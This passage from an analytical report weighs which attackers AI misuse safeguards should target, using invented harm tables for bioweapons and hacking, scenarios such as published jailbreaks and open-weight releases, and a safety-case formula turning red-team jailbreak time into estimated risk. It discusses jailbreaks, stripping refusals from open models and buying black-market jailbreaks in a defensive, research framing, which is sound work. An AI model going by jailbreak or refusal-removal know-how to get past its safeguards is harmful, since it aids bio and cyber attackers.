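| Capable groups | 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 | 100 |
| States | 3 | 20% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 600 | 12 |

The total of 1,200 expected deaths is partly based on a real forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical abilities. Multiplying that increase of 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year. The forecast does not divide this risk among groups, so the split is invented.

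States cause the most expected harm in this table, but a safeguard hardly affects them. The extra spending prevents twice as many deaths when the developer aims it at capable groups rather than novices.

| Cyberattack (invented) | Actors | Try and get through | Uplift | Damage per success | Expected damage a year | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50,000 | 2% | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
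| Capable groups | 500 | 40% | 5% | $2 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| States | 20 | 90% | 5% | $100 million | $90 million | $1.8 million |

In hacking, novices set the target for defence. There are more of them, and they can run a working program without a laboratory or any understanding of how it works. But the extra spending prevents only slightly more damage from novices than from criminal groups. If it stopped 30% of criminal groups' bypasses instead of 20%, it would prevent $6 million in damage, and criminal groups would set the target.

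### Changing one assumption at a time

Each change below starts again from the original tables. The multipliers are also invented, but they are the same in both domains so that the results are easy to compare.

| Change | Number that changes | Novices | Capable groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable open-weight model appears | Uplift | × 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | Chance of getting through | × 10 | × 2 | × 1 |
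| A rival's hosted model is far easier to break | Uplift | × 0.05 | × 0.2 | × 0.5 |
| AI agents supply missing skill | Uplift | × 5 | × 1.5 | × 1 |

Multiplying the harm prevented by these figures gives the following results. Each cell lists novices, capable groups and states in that order.

| Situation | Deaths prevented in biology | Target | Damage prevented in hacking, $ million | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
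| Original numbers | 50, 100, 12 | Capable groups | 5, 4, 1.8 | Novices |
| Open-weight model | 25, 10, 1.2 | Novices | 2.5, 0.4, 0.18 | Novices |
| Published jailbreak | 500, 200, 12 | Novices | 50, 8, 1.8 | Novices |
| Weaker rival safeguards | 2.5, 20, 6 | Capable groups | 0.25, 0.8, 0.9 | States, narrowly |
| AI agents | 250, 150, 12 | Novices | 25, 6, 1.8 | Novices |

When a comparable open-weight model appears, capable groups and states can remove its refusals and run it themselves, so they gain little by breaking into the hosted one. Some novices can't do this and don't know anyone who could do it for them. In biology, these novices become the adversary that should set the target for defence because the other groups have switched to the open model, although the danger from novices has also fallen. If someone starts selling easy access to an altered model, the novices will switch too,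 and the hosted model's safeguards will provide very little protection.

A published jailbreak gives novices a method they could not have found themselves. In biology, this makes novices the adversary that should set the target for defence, with 500 preventable deaths compared with 200 for capable groups. The developer should expect a novice to make the attempt, but test with the best attack a novice could copy. Testing only simple prompts for this group, as the original numbers might justify, would be a mistake as soon as someone posts a better one.

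In the third change, the rival model is easier to break but somewhat less capable. Most novices can get all the help they can use from it, but a state or a skilled group may still want the abilities that only the better model has. That is why states set the target in hacking, though by a narrow margin. However, an extra $1 million spent on defence against hacking now prevents less than $1 million in damage whichever group sets the target, so the developer might do better to spend that money elsewhere.

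AI agents could help novices most because novices lack the most skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using models, so some novices might do better by leaving the work to the model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a person with a systems engineering background but no hacking experience who solved four of five security challenges with an agent framework. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person who already had relevant technical skills.

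Agents can write and run code for a novice, but they can't yet do the novice's laboratory work. In the biology example, novices overtake capable groups only if the novices' uplift more than doubles while the groups' uplift stays the same. If agents improve only the written plan and the novice then fails in the laboratory, capable groups still set the target for defence.

### When attackers go elsewhere

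Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model could "shop around" for another. The cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between the models they tested, so a developer that counts only the attackers it turns away will overestimate the harm it has prevented.

Suppose 100 attackers try a model whose safeguards stop 90 of them. Of those 90, ten give up and 80 move to an equally capable rival, which stops only eight. The other 72 get the help they wanted, as do the ten who broke the first model's safeguards. So although the first developer stopped 90 attackers, only 18 end up without help. If the rival also stopped 90% of the attackers who tried it, 82 would end up without help. Improving the rival's safeguards would therefore do far more good than perfecting the first developer's, but the first developer doesn't control the rival's safeguards.

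Open-weight developers use the same reasoning to argue that a release adds little danger. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models and judged that Beam did not materially add to the threat. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam ranked first with 61%, but the next four models were within one percentage point. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models refused no more than 35.9%. Someone whose request Beam refused could therefore easily find a more compliant model, without having to remove Beam's refusals.

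This comparison is useful for judging a single release, but if ten companies each have a comparable model, each can correctly claim that withdrawing its own would change little. It also misses the build-up of small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about. The displacement argument is therefore a better reason for a shared minimum standard than for weaker safeguards at any one company. A government can raise that standard for all hosted models at once, although it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

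### From red-team hours to estimated risk

A developer who wants to replace the invented numbers with evidence can build a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes a British defence standard that defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The paper describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Once a model has them, the developer needs the second kind, and must show that the model's safeguards keep the risk low.

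*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The adversary is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who takes more than two weeks to make a serious attempt.

The developer first gives skilled red-teamers a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. It records how many requests each person gets answered and how long they spend getting past the safeguards. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their records whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The result is a curve of time spent against requests answered.

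The next step converts time into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who continue for different lengths of time. The developer calculates the uplift by subtracting the risk without the model from the risk with it.

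Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If an attacker can use *Q* answers a day, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days from an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then:

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

With safeguards, an attacker makes the same progress as before, but later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day. This takes 20 days with an unguarded model and 60 with safeguards. Having all 100 gives a 1% chance of success, and having fewer gives none. Half of attackers would continue for 20 days, but only a tenth would continue for 60, so safeguards reduce the average chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 0.1%. Suppose also that this chance would be 0.05% without any model, and that there are ten attempts a year, each of which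 would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. Safeguards then reduce the model's uplift from 4,500 expected deaths a year to 500.

Anthropic's bounty results could supply part of such a calculation. For the latest safeguard with published results, they imply that participants collectively spent an average of at least 580 hours per universal jailbreak. That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, and a novice would probably take longer. But someone who copies a published jailbreak hardly needs to search at all. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red-teamers use anything a novice could find or afford, including jailbreaks from social media and black markets. They also propose that the developer buy a black-market jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay.

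Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak appeared and the developer could not fix it. With their example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that promised to respond within a month, by restricting access if necessary, would act in time. This reasoning suits a weapons project that takes months much better than it suits hacking, which can be far quicker. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, for example, copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

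The case also assumes that only novices could use the model to raise risk above the acceptable level. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers, which is a reason to doubt that assumption for the best models. A developer would need a separate calculation for capable groups that assumes more patient attackers and uses stronger red-teamers.

The calculation measures an attacker's effort only in time, so an attack counted as a few hours of human work could also have used hundreds of dollars of automated queries. Recording queries and money as well as hours would show whether an attacker could succeed in less time by spending more.

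### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

The strongest evidence for this objection is how rarely anyone has succeeded. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots by non-state attackers who apparently intended to release an agent. The attackers released one in 23 of the plots, and none of the plots caused 100 or more casualties. If the plots were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of 100 or more casualties per plot could be anywhere from close to zero to about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. We also can't infer from these plots how often attackers would succeed with the models of late 2026.

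Errors grow when a formula multiplies several guesses together. The worked example compares two groups using ten numbers, five for each group. If each number were typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the comparison would typically be wrong by a factor of 3<sup>√10</sup>, or about 32. In the biology example, capable groups lead novices by a factor of only two, so the model isn't a reliable way to choose between them.

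Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Using cautious numbers throughout would not solve the problem, because repeated false alarms burden users and may reduce their trust in the developer. But a company that refuses to estimate and designs its safeguards for novices has still assumed that other attackers matter less or are too hard to stop.

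Changes in risk are easier to estimate than absolute levels. Nobody knows how many novices want to build a weapon, but that number cancels out when a developer compares the expected harm from novices before and after someone publishes a jailbreak. If ten times as many can now get past the model's safeguards, the expected harm from novices rises tenfold, whatever it was before. The developer can measure much of that change by giving the published method to inexperienced testers.

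New evidence can also narrow the disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. A laboratory result can therefore inform an estimate of risk, but risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift.

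The same comparison shows a weakness in safety cases. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many subjects, predicted the trial better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Clymer and colleagues rely on specialists to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. A developer could ask both groups and check whether their estimates lead to the same choice of target. Other methods at least show where people disagree. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides an attack into stages with six parameters, based on past cases, forecasts and interviews. Researchers can then test some of those judgements against new trials.
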